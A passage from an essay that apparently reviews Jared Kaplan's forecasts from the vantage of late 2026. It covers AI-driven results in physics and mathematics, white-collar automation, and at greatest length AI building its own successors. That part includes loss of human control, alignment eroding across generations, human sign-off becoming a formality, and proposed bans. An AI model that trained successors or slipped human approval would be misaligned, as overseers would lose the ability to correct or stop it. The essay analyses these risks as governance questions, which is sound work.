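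A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), gives an example of such a formula. For five gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity, the full expression has 44 terms, but in one region it simplifies to a product of three short factors. Finding patterns like this is real research in the field where Kaplan trained. However, Schwartz noted that physicists still had to direct the AI to the problem.

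By the autumn, AI had largely mastered calculations of this kind. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested AI on 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 each, and did almost as well without web search. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) explains that Astra's score first seemed to be just under 90%, but when Raju's team showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in the human work. This is a large advance on ten months earlier, when Claude couldn't find its own mistakes.

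The proofs of autumn 2026 went further. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts. On November 20, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. According to 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a computer has checked the proof, which is about 17 million lines of code.

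In 2025, Kaplan grouped mathematics with theoretical physics because people can make progress in both "just by thinking". AI has since advanced further in mathematics. Raju wrote in October of a "current lack of agent-led breakthroughs" in theoretical physics. 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) put physics only six to 12 months behind mathematics, which would let it catch up well before January 2029. But a computer can check a proof, while nobody can yet build the experiments that would test most theories of quantum gravity. If AI needs clear feedback to improve, the deepest parts of physics may lag for much longer than a year.

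Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, told Wolchover in January 2026 that she doubted Kaplan's forecast because chatbots made mistakes. She also thought they were making students worse at physics, and that the field needed people to "sit down and think of new solutions" to its big puzzles. Her objection about mistakes is now much weaker, at least for calculations, but there is somewhat more reason to worry about training. According to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now, and young physicists have traditionally built their intuition by doing calculations by hand.

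Established physicists are using AI without being replaced by it. Witten credits Claude Opus in recent papers, Kagan-Kans reports, and Andreas Karch of the University of Texas runs AI agents around the clock. Submissions to the main online archive for high-energy theory rose by about 30% in a year, after never growing by more than 8% a year in the previous two decades. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, said in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* that "Human physics is not over", even though AI was "massively speeding up calculations".

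This fits 4gravitons' argument that institutions would determine the pace. He also points out that Witten is retired, so no university could save a salary by replacing him. AI could plausibly be writing papers as good as Witten's by January 2029, but it would have to get much better at choosing problems. It is much less likely that most theorists will have lost their jobs by then.

### White-collar work

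Kaplan's December 2025 forecast is about what AI will be able to do, even if employers are slow to use it. METR's results are the best public evidence on ability, but they come mainly from software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who read the trend as a forecast for knowledge work in general. Lawyers and managers often work on problems where no test can show whether the answer is right.

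In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar objection to a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli argues that rapid progress in automating AI research is weak evidence for this, because other fields may need data that AI developers can't easily collect. Kaplan's claim could come true even if Tadepalli is right, since AI could do "most" white-collar work without doing the hardest parts or matching the best experts.

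Labour statistics are inconclusive. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attributed the gap to people never being hired and named AI only as a possible cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

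Kaplan raised a version of this problem himself in his 2024 slides, where he called the economy "probably the most compelling argument" for doubting rapid progress. He asked why AI's share of it wasn't already much larger if AI could automate knowledge work in about five years. Part of the answer is that a small share can grow fast. A 1% share that doubles every year reaches 32% after five years. In 2025 he also suggested that AI was improving faster than companies could build it into their work, and compared it to electricity, which brought its full benefits only after factories had reorganized around it. If he is right about the delay, AI could reach human level on his schedule long before the effect shows up clearly in employment figures. A fair test would have to give AI a broad sample of real office work, including tasks with no answer key, and compare its results with those of the people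 who do that work now.

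## The decision on letting AI train its successors

In his December 2025 Guardian interview, Kaplan said he expected humanity to face a choice between 2027 and 2030 about whether to let AI train its successors. He called this "in some ways the ultimate risk". In this scenario, an AI about as capable as people would make a more capable one, which would help make the next, and nobody could know where the process would end. A year later, AI writes most of Anthropic's code and runs many of its experiments, but people still set the research direction.

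Kaplan worried that people might lose control of such systems, or that someone might keep control and use them to seize power. He was optimistic about alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) for systems up to human level, but not beyond it. The distinction makes sense because people can check the work of an AI that is no smarter than they are, but they would have to trust other AIs to check the work of a smarter one.

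In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark explains how people could lose control of AI without any single large failure. If each generation of AI passes on 99.9% of its alignment to the next, about 95% ($0.999^{50}$) is left after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody repairs the errors along the way. Alignment would improve if each generation fixed more flaws than it introduced, so a lot depends on whether people or AIs can find the flaws.

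### From writing code to building a successor

Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, means that AI systems design and train their own successors, each more capable than the last. AI could take over the work in stages:

1. AI writes the code that people ask for.
2. AI runs experiments to reach a goal that people have set.
3. AI chooses which research directions are worth pursuing.
4. AI builds its successor with no human in the loop.

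Kaplan's decision is about whether to let AI build its own successor. Most of the public evidence on how close AI has come to doing that is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Clark (2026) said in an October speech to the IMF, reprinted in *Import AI 477*, that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much as in the company's first four years. All of these figures are Anthropic's own.

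Lines of code overstate progress because they measure quantity, not value. Claude can write a lot of code at almost no cost, and it does chores that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on them, so Claude didn't save Anthropic that much time. The company accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat high.

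Claude is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result is not a reason to expect the same speed-up in real training.

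Another experiment bears on Kaplan's worry about AI beyond human level. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as people would have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

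AI does less well when the task is closer to building a successor. On PostTrainBench, a test in which AI carries out the later stages of training small models, the best systems scored 25–28% in April 2026, according to Clark. The versions trained by human researchers scored 51%.

There is less evidence on how well AI chooses research directions. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path. It showed various models the work up to that point and had another Claude judge whether the model or the human had the better next step. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude can apparently catch some bad decisions, but leading a research programme requires much more.

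### Whether AI is speeding up AI progress

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's score on a combined index of benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

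Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

The doubling could be an overestimate. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The speed-up may also apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that from released models alone, one could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. METR took no payment, but it relied on Anthropic's data, and Anthropic redacted most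 of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

Even a doubling is far less than an eightfold increase in code. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic cites, helps to explain the difference. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

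If writing code were half of AI research and became eight times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. Even if code could be written instantly, research would only go twice as fast. Anthropic has already found that human code review delays the rest of the work.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both of the company's statements can be true if AI's help now produces gains that used to come from elsewhere, but in that case self-improvement isn't yet raising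 the pace of progress. The October finding is also a good reason not to infer faster progress from the share of code that AI writes.

### How soon AI could build its successor

In May 2026, Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involved at 60% or more by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his odds for 2027 as 30%. The end of 2028 is the midpoint of Kaplan's window, but people should decide whether to let AI train its successors before anyone uses such an AI, so if Clark is right, 2030 would probably be too late. Their agreement is weak confirmation because they co-founded the same company and see much of the same evidence, although Clark says he relied mainly on public information.

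Clark argued that most AI progress is routine. Researchers scale a system up, see what breaks, fix it and repeat, and AI was already good at that kind of work. He doubted that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, partly because nothing comparable had followed Move 37, a surprising move by Google's AlphaGo in a 2016 Go match. AI's mathematical proofs in the autumn of 2026 have weakened that doubt. Clark also expected AI to train a successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for a model well behind the best. That would be a useful early sign for Kaplan's forecast.

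METR's findings led some forecasters to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. These dates are extrapolated from a trend only about a year old, so they should carry less weight than the finding that progress has sped up.

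### One decision or many small ones

Nobody can decide for all of humanity. Companies control the compute, and governments could restrict how they use it. When Anthropic described the purpose of its research institute, it asked who should be told if recursive self-improvement began, and how such systems should be governed. Axios reported that the institute's agenda includes a "fire drill" to test how lab leaders, boards and governments would decide.

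Companies are arguably already making this choice, a little at a time. They hand over coding, then experiments, then some of the checking, and none of these steps looks like a decision about the future of humanity. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents were already working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and people who can't read the work have only limited control over it.

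On the other view, full autonomy remains a separate step. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". A large training run uses a lot of compute, so someone has to approve it. A company could automate everything else and still refuse to let AI start that run by itself.

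There may well be such a final step, but events so far fit the gradual view better. By the time a company considers dropping human approval, that approval may have become a formality. A better test is whether the person signing off understands the plan well enough to reject it.

Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, as Cotra explains. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. A private version of the report called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)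 agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic's share prospectus conceded that the company "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had. If it is this hard to tell when even a numerical threshold has been crossed, people could easily miss the moment of choice that Kaplan described.

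His forecast runs until the end of 2030. It fails if by then AI can't build a better successor without people and no government has had to decide whether to allow it. If AI gains the ability in time but companies simply go ahead, Kaplan will have been right about the technology but wrong to expect humanity to make the decision. A ban passed by then would count in his favour even if AI couldn't yet do what the ban prohibited.

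### Attempts to make the decision

Some politicians want Congress to decide. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. The same month, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

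The narrower ban is closer to Kaplan's question, but its effect would depend on how Congress defined it. If it covered AI that writes code for developing other AI, it would outlaw the way Anthropic and OpenAI already work. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents grew rapidly this year (Willison, 2026). If the ban covered only fully autonomous AI development, a company might comply by having one employee approve each step.

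Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and wrote that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The company had said in June that it would expect to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a lab pausing alone would mostly change who was in front, and that companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos. These are real obstacles, but every company can use the same reasoning to carry on while it waits for the others.

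Kaplan joined this debate in early December 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's pretraining losses and proposed that labs agree on a shared limit on loss until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Kaplan replied with an essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. The essay gives Anthropic's losses since the first Claude model in 2023, along with its internal capability scores. The data cover three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

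Pretraining loss, the quantity Kaplan studied in 2020, could therefore become part of an agreement to slow down. Labs would first have to measure it on the same text and allow for their different ways of splitting text into tokens. Limiting it also wouldn't restrain gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Limits on compute also have gaps. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each to train, so a limit at that level would have missed them. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would come too late, because an unreleased model can already help train the next one.
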